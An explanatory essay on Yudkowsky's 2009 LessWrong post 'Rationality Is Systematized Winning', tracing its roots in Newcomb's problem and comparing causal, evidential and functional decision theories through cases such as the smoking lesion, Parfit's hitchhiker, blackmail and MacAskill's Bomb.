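# Yudkowsky's "Rationality Is Systematized Winning": judging ways of thinking by their results

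## What the 2009 post says

"Rationality Is Systematized Winning" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published in April 2009 on LessWrong, a forum he had founded earlier that year for people who wanted to think more clearly. A later reposting, *[SEQ RERUN] Rationality is Systematized Winning*, gives the day as 3 April. Yudkowsky argues that a way of thinking counts as rational only if it reliably gets people what they want, no matter how sensible it looks.

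Yudkowsky had defined his terms eighteen days earlier, on 16 March according to *[SEQ RERUN] What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, another repost. The original essay, *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, gives the word two meanings. Epistemic rationality, in the wording of the later book version, is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs". For example, someone who believes in a bookcase that isn't there has an inaccurate mental map of the room, and discovers the error when they go to fetch a book. Instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values", which means choosing actions that lead to outcomes one ranks higher. Yudkowsky sometimes calls this second kind "winning".

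The word "winning" misleads people because in ordinary English it implies beating somebody. Yudkowsky means achieving any goal, explicitly including the welfare of other people. His example is a child on a railway track. Running away would benefit him, but he hopes he would at least try to drag the child clear. For someone who wants the child to live, saving the child is winning. Winning also includes progress towards something the person will never see, such as the end of a disease a century from now. One commenter under the April post complained that "winning" still called up the man who climbs the corporate ladder by betrayal. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the definition.

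Decision theorists have a standard way of making instrumental rationality precise. They give each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, for how much the agent wants it, and then average over the outcomes an act might have, weighting each by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(*o*) × U(*o*)

Here P_A(*o*) is the probability of the outcome, supposing the agent chooses act A. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. If utility is proportional to money, a bet on a fair coin that pays £100 on heads and costs £50 on tails is worth £25, so the agent should take it even though it loses half the time.

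The phrase "on the supposition that" hides a dispute, and the April post grew out of it. In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky states it, a superbeing called Omega sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Omega has already filled box B if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. It has played this game many times and has been right in 99 cases out of 100. The player may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and the payoffs are these:

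| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good an outcome the player should expect given that they perform each act, and it recommends taking only box B.

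### The argument

Yudkowsky begins by saying that he may have to stop telling readers "rationalists should win", because people take it to mean something else. Near the end he says they took it to mean that anyone who declared themselves a rationalist would immediately acquire an invincible spirit and get everything they wanted without effort, whatever their disadvantages.

Yudkowsky says the slogan actually came from Newcomb's problem. He wanted to reject what he sees as the dominant view in philosophy and decision theory. On that view, taking both boxes is the only reasonable choice, and the fact that Omega happens to reward a certain kind of unreasonable person doesn't count against being reasonable. He gives no calculation, and his only argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. He objects to people deciding which procedure is reasonable before they look at how well it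 performs.

Yudkowsky illustrates the order he prefers by quoting Miyamoto Musashi, the seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman. Musashi taught that what matters on taking up a sword is "your intention to cut the enemy, whatever the means". Parrying, striking or touching the other blade is worth doing only as part of the movement that cuts. A swordsman who thinks only about striking well won't manage the cut. Yudkowsky adds that after a wrong answer "it is futile to protest that you acted with propriety".

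Yudkowsky rejects the idea that reason is a certain "ritual of cognition", his phrase for a procedure people follow because it seems proper, whether or not it works. On this view, reason is how professors talk to each other in debate halls. It is often useful, but a prudent person will drop it if barbarians attack the hall. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who talks of abandoning reason when it fails has already agreed that the debating manners *were* reason. He wants to reclaim the word "reason", and argues that if a supposedly irrational agent is beating you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you have been calling rational.

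Yudkowsky describes a rationalist who keeps losing but clings to the procedure he learned. This person consoles himself that he has behaved virtuously, that the universe is unfair, and that those who got ahead cheated by not doing it the rational way. "Not whine, win," Yudkowsky writes. When the losses pile up, Yudkowsky blames the person's grasp of the art, not the art itself. A critic could fairly object that if every failure is the practitioner's, no result can count against the art, which shelters rationality from the very test Yudkowsky proposes. He could reply that "the art" means whatever works, not a particular set of techniques, so any technique can fail the test and be dropped, including those recommended on LessWrong by him or anyone else.

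He draws a parallel with beliefs. A person may think X is the reasonable thing to believe, because most modern people seem to believe it or because it has some similar appeal, when the world is plainly Y. He had made the same point in the March essay, where he said that anyone who says "It's rational for me to believe X, but the truth is Y" is probably using "rational" in a different sense from his. He judges both beliefs and actions by a standard outside the procedure that produced them, which is accuracy for beliefs and getting what one wants for actions.

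At the end of the post, Yudkowsky returns to Musashi, who described the way of his school as "the spirit of winning, whatever the weapon and whatever its size", and tentatively offers three replacements for the old slogan: rationality is the spirit of winning, the Way of winning, or systematized winning. He then asks readers to post a better suggestion if they have one. The third wording became the title and remained in use.

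Yudkowsky meant "systematized winning" more as a pointer than as a formal definition. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* he grants that problems like Newcomb's raise doubts about the exact rules of decision theory, and says that where the best formal theories fail, one can go back to simpler ideas like "truth" and "winning". He compares this to someone just starting to study fire, who does better to point at a campfire than to define fire by a chemical theory that may be wrong.

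### Luck and expectations

Readers objected that agents control their choices but not whether they win. One commenter preferred Wikipedia's definition at the time, in which a rational agent picks the action with the best *expected* performance given what it knows; its actual performance also depends on how hostile its surroundings are and on the beliefs it started with. Tim Tyler, another LessWrong commenter, made a similar case against an earlier form of the slogan. He asked whether Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue proved that Kasparov was irrational. Even a highly rational player can lose to a stronger one or because they lack information.

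A foolish choice can also turn out well. *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide on LessWrong, takes an example from a 2009 book by the philosopher Martin Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his force of 8,000. A blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won. Peterson calls the decision right, because no alternative could have turned out better, but irrational, because the Swedes had no good reason to expect the blizzard.

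A lottery shows the difference. In a town of 10,000 people with $1,000 each, half buy a $100 ticket, and one of them wins $300,000. Each ticket has one chance in 5,000 of winning, so it returns $60 on average, a loss of $40. After the draw, the 5,000 who didn't play still have $1,000 each. Of those who played, 4,999 have $900 each and one has $300,900. The richest person in town made a bad bet, so anyone who judged ways of thinking by who ended up richest would copy the wrong one.

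Yudkowsky addresses this with the word "systematized." He judges a method by how it does predictably, over many cases, rather than by its best single result. Even after one draw, the players average $960 and the abstainers $1,000, so the better policy shows in the averages, although the top result belongs to a player. If the same people play ten rounds, the players' average falls to $600, and at least 4,990 of the 5,000 have nothing left.

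(The sum assumes that each dollar matters as much as the next. Someone who will die without a $200,000 operation, and who has no other way to pay for it, may be quite right to buy the ticket. Expected utility weighs what the agent wants, and money is only a stand-in.)

In *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, a LessWrong contributor complains that people tend to drop "systematized" and say "rationality is winning", which the contributor calls a bit of a trap. In *Rationality and Winning*, another contributor describes a reader who knew most of Yudkowsky's essays but still thought the contributor accepted "life success" as an important metric for rationality. The contributor blames this confusion partly on slogans like "rationality is winning".

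Yudkowsky answered the objection in the comments. He did not deny the role of luck, but wrote that defining rationality by expected performance leads people to excuse their ruined plans by saying that the expected performance was great. He pointed to failed trading companies that blamed the market for a move that should not have happened once in the lifetime of the universe. He added that a rational agent tries to actually get money, and calculates expectations because it has nothing better to go on. If it were trying to maximise its expectation, it could overwrite its beliefs about the lottery and expect to be rich.

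An example from the same discussion shows how far a loss should count against one's reasoning. Suppose all your neighbours play the lottery while you laugh at them, and every week somebody on your street wins. If ten of the 5,000 players are your neighbours, a fair draw produces a winner from your street one week in 500. Suppose also that you had put the odds at a million to one against somebody having rigged the draw so that your street always won. After one win, the odds are still about 2,000 to one against rigging. After three wins in a row, which a fair draw would produce once in 125 million tries, they are 125 to one in favour. A single win therefore gives you little reason to think you have misjudged the lottery, but a steady run of them is overwhelming evidence that you have, and someone who keeps citing the $60 average return is ignoring that evidence.

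Cases in which the expectations themselves are bad are harder. A buyer might sincerely believe that each ticket has one chance in 1,000. The ticket would then be worth $300, and paying $100 for it would maximise expected utility. Whether the purchase is rational depends on which probabilities go into the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several readings: the agent's own degrees of belief, the objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The buyer is rational on the first reading but not on the second. The third depends on the buyer's evidence, and since the odds are printed on the ticket, the buyer is irrational on that reading too. One commenter under the post proposed roughly this last reading, on which an agent's expectations must be epistemically rational before acting on them can be instrumentally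 rational. That seems the best repair available, and it also accounts for the trading companies, whose fault on this view was in their forecasts.

Another example from the comments has two people looking at the same bet on two dice, which pays $100 if they sum to less than five, loses $10 if they sum to more than five, and pays nothing on exactly five. For someone who has seen neither die, the bet is worth about $9.44 on average. Someone who has glimpsed a six knows it is a certain loss of $10. The first person takes the bet and loses, but has made no mistake. Repeating the bet would distinguish this person from the fool in the lottery, but many decisions come only once or in a form nobody has met before, so there is no run of results to consult. One has to decide which past cases are similar and how much confidence they justify, and the instruction to win includes no method for doing this.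 Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, make this point against choosing norms of rationality by asking which of them wins. They argue that "winning" gives little guidance until one adds further principles about what to believe and how to choose.

### The 2023 clarification

Yudkowsky returned to the post's wording in a remark dated 26 December 2023, which a reader copied into the comments under the post without linking to the original. He wrote that he would have used more technical language if he had thought harder about how the internet can take a phrase out of context. In his new version, how much you are currently winning is "a sanity check on the maximum amount ...". He added that whenever you catch yourself saying that the winning strategy is not the most rational one, you should "check the meaning of your words and not just your reasoning".

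The first of the two sentences is the bigger change. It treats success as a limit on how rational people may claim to be, no longer as a measure of how rational they are. The lottery winner gets no credit, because a high limit does not show that anyone reaches it. People who call themselves masters of rational thought while their projects keep failing need to explain the failures. Read strictly, the limit would still be unfair to anyone who began with little or had one piece of terrible luck, since they might be more rational than their results would let them claim. "Sanity check" suggests a looser reading, in which poor results are a reason to review one's methods, which may turn out to have been fine. The second sentence keeps the demand that Yudkowsky first made about Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers do say that the winning strategy is not the rational one.

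## Newcomb's problem: should the richer choice count as the rational one?

Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer, but they deny that this makes one-boxing the rational choice. They counter Yudkowsky's calculation with their own.

If Omega is right 99 times in 100, a player who takes only box B has a 99% chance of finding the million there, so the choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. A player who takes both boxes finds the million only when Omega has made a mistake:

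0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Omega doesn't need to be nearly that accurate. If it is right with probability R whichever choice the player makes, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxers do better whenever R is above 50.05%. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that people who argue from these averages tend to assume an accuracy of 90% or 95%, but that their argument works equally well at 51%. At that accuracy, one-boxers would average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

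The calculation for taking both boxes doesn't use R. Omega has already filled box B or left it empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Philosophers say that taking both boxes "dominates" because it yields more whether box B is full or empty. A friend who could see into box B would always advise the player to take both.

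Both sides do the arithmetic correctly. EDT's probability that the box is full depends on the choice, because the choice is evidence of what Omega predicted, while CDT uses the same probability for both choices.

### Yudkowsky's case for one box

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" They are arguing that a decision theory must be wrong if the people who follow it predictably end up poorer. Yudkowsky gave his version of the argument in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* in January 2008, fifteen months before the post on systematized winning. He admits that it doesn't refute CDT conclusively, which would take a full rival theory. He said he had worked one out but wrote too slowly to publish it.

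Yudkowsky first answers the complaint that Omega favours irrational people. He can imagine beings whose rewards have nothing to do with what people choose. One might pay only people born with a particular gene. Another might pay only people who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, and give nothing to anyone who picks the same option for another reason. But Omega pays anyone it expects to take only box B, however they reach that decision. So a causal decision theorist can keep believing that nothing they do will change what is in box B, leave the $1,000 behind anyway, and get the million.

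Yudkowsky also holds that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices". It makes sense to envy people their genes or their cheerful temperament, which one can't simply decide to have, but anyone can make a choice. If you claim to be more rational than someone and still wish you had chosen as they did, his advice is "Just do the act you envy."

Finally, Yudkowsky would decide what to call reasonable only after looking at who leaves with the most money and working out what kind of agent tends to do so. Philosophers usually start with an idea of what is reasonable, and then find that reasonable people leave with $1,000. He warns against explaining away the one-boxers' success as an unfair advantage. People who don't jump off cliffs do better than people who do, and it would be absurd to call their refusal to jump an unfair advantage.

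Yudkowsky also gives a version with higher stakes, in which your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B might hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would be tempted to make the "unreasonable" choice of taking only box B. Many people would, but the example also supports two-boxing, because if box B is already empty, a parent who leaves box A behind gives up the only serum available.

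### The causal theorists' reply

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered for the two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because there was no million in the box by the time they chose. A typical one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum, while a typical two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the larger. On this view, one-boxers are richer because Omega offered them better options, even though they chose the worse of the two.

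James Joyce, another philosopher, applied this to envy in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. In Joyce's version, a rich psychologist offers you $1,000. If he predicted that you would refuse it, he has already put $1,000,000 into your bank account. Irene refuses and has the million, while Rachel accepts and gets only the $1,000. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, because then she would have had the million. But she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Her account had no million in it, so refusing would only have cost her $1,000.

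Two-boxers often say that Omega rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky is right to reply that it rewards a predicted choice, whatever the reasons behind it. But he has no answer to Joyce's point about options. He says that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, while Joyce says that Rachel envies the money that was in Irene's account before Irene chose. They disagree about whether Irene's choice deserves credit for that money, so Yudkowsky can't assume that it does. His cliff example has the same weakness, because jumping causes the fall, but both sides agree that taking the $1,000 doesn't empty the account.

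They also agree that a causal decision theorist who can commit to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction should do so, because the commitment would cause Omega to fill the box. An agent that could rewrite its own code could easily commit itself this way. The dispute is about players who face the boxes without having committed.

Some causal theorists have looked for their own connection between rationality and riches. In *Riches and Rationality*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a debate in which the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. This seems to deny one-boxers credit for money that was there before they chose. Another paper, *Richness and rationality*, defends the more modest view that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't settle whether causal decision theory is right.

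Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% towards one, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis. Yudkowsky described two-boxing as the "dominant consensus" in modern decision theory, which fits the specialists but not philosophers in general.

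### Testing acts and testing theories

Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) offers the best account of why the two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Greene treats a decision problem as an experiment, like a drug trial, in which the experimenter changes one thing and holds constant everything the change can't affect.

The experimenter can measure the causal effect of either the act or the decision theory behind it. If the experimenter changes the act, the prediction stays the same because Omega has already made it, and players get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. If the experimenter changes the decision theory, the experiment has to start when a player adopts the theory, before Omega makes its prediction, so the prediction can change too. Players whose theory recommends one box then tend to get $1,000,000, and those whose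 theory recommends two tend to get $1,000.

Greene thinks we should test theories by their results. If people have the same goals and don't differ in ability, information or luck, it would be odd for their rationality to hold them back. Yudkowsky has much the same thought, but Greene's version makes clear that Yudkowsky has to defend testing theories rather than individual acts. A causal theorist can accept that one-boxing theories make people richer, and reply that a player standing in front of the boxes is choosing an act and can no longer choose which theory they arrived with. Greene says that people who take this view should admit that rational agents end up worse off, without softening it by claiming that Omega rewards irrationality.

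The distinction also corrects Yudkowsky's advice to start with the agents who do best. In a standard example, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Someone who started with the healthiest people would notice that few of them smoke, and might give up the pleasure of smoking without becoming any healthier. Greene's experiments avoid this mistake because neither smoking nor adopting a different decision theory affects who has the lesion. Yudkowsky can avoid it too, since he doesn't count rewards for having particular genes. But he then needs to ask how people would fare if they decided differently, not just who is doing well.

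### When both boxes are transparent

In another version, both boxes are transparent, so the player sees whether the million is there before choosing. CDT still recommends taking both. EDT now does too, because once the player can see the money, their choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Omega foresees this and usually leaves box B empty for followers of either theory. The people who tend to find a million are those who would look at it and still leave the $1,000 behind, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection applies to EDT as well as CDT.

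Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, recommends leaving the $1,000. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people "insane" for thinking this is rational.

The problem needs careful wording. Neal points out that Omega can't be right about a player who would take both boxes if they saw that box B was full, but only box B if they saw that it was empty. One solution is to have Omega predict only what the player would do if they saw that box B was full.

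Yudkowsky's advice about envy fails if the players can see into box B. Suppose Rachel sees that hers is empty, while Irene, in the next room, sees that hers is full. Irene leaves her $1,000 behind and goes home with a million. If Rachel also leaves her $1,000, she goes home with nothing. To get the million, she would have had to be, before Omega made its prediction, someone who would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. The same is true in the original problem of anyone whose box B is empty, although the player can't see that it is. A one-boxer can still defend taking one box as the policy that makes more money, but Yudkowsky presented it as a mere choice that anyone is free to make.

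### Which contests are fair?

A standard based on winning has to limit what agents can be rewarded for. In the 2009 post, Yudkowsky tells readers to reconsider what they call rational when a supposedly irrational agent keeps beating them. If the being that rewards people for choosing alphabetically ran the world, those people would predictably be richer than careful reasoners. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's advice would make choosing alphabetically rational in that world.

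(In Newcomb's problem itself, alphabetical choosers get the million if they call their options "take both boxes" and "take only box B". If they call them "one box" and "two boxes", they lose it.)

The usual solution is to compare decision theories only on fair problems, which reward agents for what they choose or would choose, not for how they reach the choice. Greene has a similar condition. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is useless. Newcomb's problem meets this definition of fairness, since Omega's decision depends only on whether it expects the player to take one box. But the definition allows rewards for what people *would* choose, and Lewis's complaint is about exactly such a reward. Anyone who thinks a fair contest must offer all players the same options will say that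 Newcomb's problem is unfair.

Lewis himself considered a predictor who pays only the irrational. Suppose Omega announces that it will now put a million in box B only for players it expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Lewis shows that this is impossible:

- If EDT calls one-boxing irrational, Omega will pay those it expects to one-box. One-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all.
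- If EDT calls two-boxing irrational, Omega will pay those it expects to two-box, and EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT is indifferent, Omega will pay nobody. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT isn't indifferent.

A follower of EDT can therefore deny that anyone could openly and reliably reward irrational choices. Lewis had hoped both sides could agree that this was possible, but he concluded that "it's a standoff". Yudkowsky can deny it too. If the rational choice is the one that predictably pays, then openly and reliably rewarding a choice makes it rational. His position is consistent, but it wouldn't persuade Lewis, who uses "irrational" to mean something else.

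Joar Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, raises a broader difficulty by giving a recipe that, for any decision theory, produces a problem in which another theory seems to do better. One response is that followers of the two theories don't face equivalent problems. Skalse notes that this response would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. Lewis could welcome that, since he thinks one-boxers and two-boxers have different options.

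### Keeping score

Caspar Oesterheld, who writes on decision theory, doubts that decision theories' performance can be compared neutrally, even in a single problem. A forum post whose title begins *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives* quotes his argument. He suspects that agreeing on a measure of performance is about as hard as agreeing on a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to derive one from the other. In Newcomb's problem, EDT does better if we compare the average winnings of people who make each choice, but CDT does better if we measure how much each choice adds to what the player would otherwise have had.

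The post's author replies that this may ask too much, and suggests something like using only fair problems. But that settles only which problems to use, and both sides can accept Newcomb's problem as fair while scoring it differently. Oesterheld's objection seems right to me for CDT and EDT, since we can't choose between them by results until we have decided which results to count.

Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes measuring a theory by how much people would win on average if a policy-maker got everyone to follow it. This is close to Greene's experiment with theories, and the result depends on how Omega makes its predictions. Suppose switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance that Omega predicts two-boxing by Δ. Each player then gains $1,000 from the extra box and loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average from box B. CDT therefore does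 better if Δ is below one in a thousand, and EDT does better if it is above.

If Omega can detect signs of how people think, for example from their brain activity, Δ could be close to 1. If it bases its predictions only on age and sex, Δ is zero, because teaching people a new decision theory doesn't change either. CDT then wins, even if Omega's predictions were quite accurate before the policy-maker intervened.

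Neal also asks how the predictor works, and starts with one that people could build today. It would sort players into categories by such things as height, birthplace and whether they had taken a philosophy course. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. By mixing its guesses in the right proportions, the predictor can be right about 77% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. One-boxers would then average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000. Neal still recommends taking both boxes, because changing your mind in front of the boxes doesn't move you into another category.

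Neal argues that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, players can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. The simulation's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose a player sees a 50% chance of being the simulation and would want the real person to get the money. On average, taking one box then gains $500,000 and costs $500, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends it too.

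Both papers challenge Yudkowsky's claim that Omega rewards only choices. A predictor that judges people by category is more like the being that rewards a gene, and a two-boxer could envy the one-boxers it pays without having chosen badly. A record of correct predictions doesn't by itself show which kind of predictor Omega is. Someone who wants to win needs to know whether Omega would have predicted differently if they had been disposed to choose differently. If it would, one-boxing is the policy that earns more, although a causal theorist will still deny that this makes it the rational act once the boxes are on the table.

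## Decision rules for artificial agents

The builder of an artificial agent can choose its decision rule before anyone predicts what it will do. In 2008 Yudkowsky was working on AI that could rewrite its own code, and he argued that such a program wouldn't keep following causal decision theory (CDT).

Even causal decision theorists think it is better to commit to taking only box B before Omega makes its prediction. A program that follows causal decision theory and expects to meet Omega next week would therefore rewrite itself now to do so.

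A program that expects some Newcomb-like problem, but not a particular one, has a harder task because it must become the kind of agent that does well on such problems in general. Yudkowsky asked what that agent would look like and whether anyone could specify it formally. If so, a designer could install the right decision rule at the start, and the program would have no reason to rewrite it.

Yudkowsky says he already had such a theory in 2008, so it can't have come from the 2009 slogan. The slogan states the standard he used to judge decision theories, including his own. In the 2008 essay, reproduced on Read the Sequences, he applies that standard even to the probability theory he recommends everywhere else. He would throw out "Bayes" if the choices it led to systematically earned less than those of some alternative.

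The self-modification argument proves less than it seems to, because an agent following CDT would abandon it only for future problems. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that the agent would keep using CDT in any problem that has already begun. A program that rewrites itself on Monday will still take both boxes if Omega examined it on Sunday. They think the correct theory should recommend its own use, and they count CDT's failure to do so against it. They also report that James Joyce, in conversation in 2015, accepted this inconsistency over time as rational.

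A causal decision theorist can also agree that builders should make agents that one-box, since installing that rule is an act with good effects. Yudkowsky's standard is easiest to defend in this case, because a builder actually chooses a rule.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky published a book-length account of timeless decision theory in 2010. Timeless decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the result of the computation it is running, wherever that computation takes place. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) presents it as an answer to the systematic failures of causal decision theory and evidential decision theory. Under Dai's theory, the agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do after each possible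 observation, and judges that policy as though the agent had not yet observed anything. In a 2015 note added to his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Dai's theory dominates his own.

FDT followed in 2017. All three of the rules that Yudkowsky and Soares compare tell the agent to pick the act *a* with the highest expected utility. They differ in how the agent should imagine choosing *a*. If V is the utility of the outcome and *x* is what the agent has observed, the agent should maximise:

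- EDT: E(V | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

An EDT agent treats its act as evidence and revises its estimate of everything that tends to go with that act. The "do" in the other two formulas, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one variable by hand, working out what changes as a result, and leaving everything else alone. CDT applies this operation to the physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure, given its probabilities P, its map G of what depends on what, and its observations.

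Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336. They think it makes equally little sense to imagine the agent deciding differently while an accurate prediction of its decision stays the same.

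They test the rules on several problems, using dollars to stand for utility. In their version of the smoking lesion, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 and does no harm, while escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert. She will take the agent to the city only if she believes the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

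The table shows what each rule recommends and the average result:

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box: $990,000 | both boxes: $11,000 | one box: $990,000 |
| Smoking lesion, agent has it | refrain: $10,000 | smoke: $11,000 | smoke: $11,000 |
| Smoking lesion, agent doesn't | refrain: $990,000 | smoke: $991,000 | smoke: $991,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay: −$990,000 | don't pay: −$990,000 | pay: −$10,990 |

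FDT takes one box and yet smokes because Omega reasons about the agent's decision and the lesion doesn't. When an FDT agent imagines its procedure producing "two boxes", it must also imagine Omega foreseeing this and leaving box B empty. When it imagines its procedure producing "smoke", its chance of having the lesion doesn't change. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point by imagining a CDT agent that is offered, in advance, a binding promise to take one box and another not to smoke. The agent would accept the first, which makes it more likely to get the million, and refuse the second, which wouldn't improve its health.

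Followers of EDT have a good reply to the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices its own craving already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

They offer a better case against EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the termites are there. Anyone who can predict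 an EDT agent this well can get her to pay for good news about things that were true anyway.

FDT differs from both EDT and CDT on the hitchhiker problem. Once in the city, EDT and CDT agents treat the rescue as settled, so they consider only the $1,000 loss and don't pay. An FDT agent considers what would have happened if its procedure produced "don't pay" on reaching the city. It would probably still be in the desert, so it pays. The choice to take only one transparent box, which visibly holds $1 million, has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told.

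FDT can't yet be used as a general method for building agents, because somebody has to supply the map G. Pearl showed how to work out what causes what from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent way to work out what depends on a decision procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, develops this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If a procedure outputs "one box", that is a mathematical fact, so an agent that imagines it outputting "two boxes" is imagining a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommended two boxes, it would follow that box B is empty, but also that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason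 comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. This shows that people can reason this way, but it doesn't give a programmer a method for building an agent that can.

### Blackmail and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail among FDT's successes. In their example, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, but she does so only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents attract blackmail because they pay the $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. FDT agents refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly doesn't start the program.

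If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, an agent following FDT considers the average cost of refusing. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses even after receiving the letter. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the agent pays.

Schwarz lowers the price to $1. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment would keep it secret. You know you will never be in this situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone later. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not perfect, at avoiding people who would refuse. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are very unlikely to be blackmailed. (If ruin costs $1,000,000, this holds as long as she mistakenly blackmails fewer than one refuser in a million.) Schwarz calls this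 advice insane because, as he writes, "You are being blackmailed," and you can no longer choose not to be.

William MacAskill, another philosopher, proposed a case with higher stakes in 2019, called "Bomb". You must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will kill you painfully if you take that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

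FDT recommends the left box. Agents who would take it even if they saw a bomb inside almost never see one, so they almost always save $100. Even if a life is valued at a billion dollars, their expected loss from the risk of dying is far less than a cent. But an agent who already sees the bomb could survive by paying $100 for the right box.

Defenders of FDT reply that such agents hardly ever face that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is better to be the kind of agent that refuses, even if this sometimes means a bad outcome in the world the agent is actually in. This is a good answer for someone building agents. Someone who sends out a million agents should prefer a rule that earns each of them an extra $100, and accept a tiny chance of losing one.

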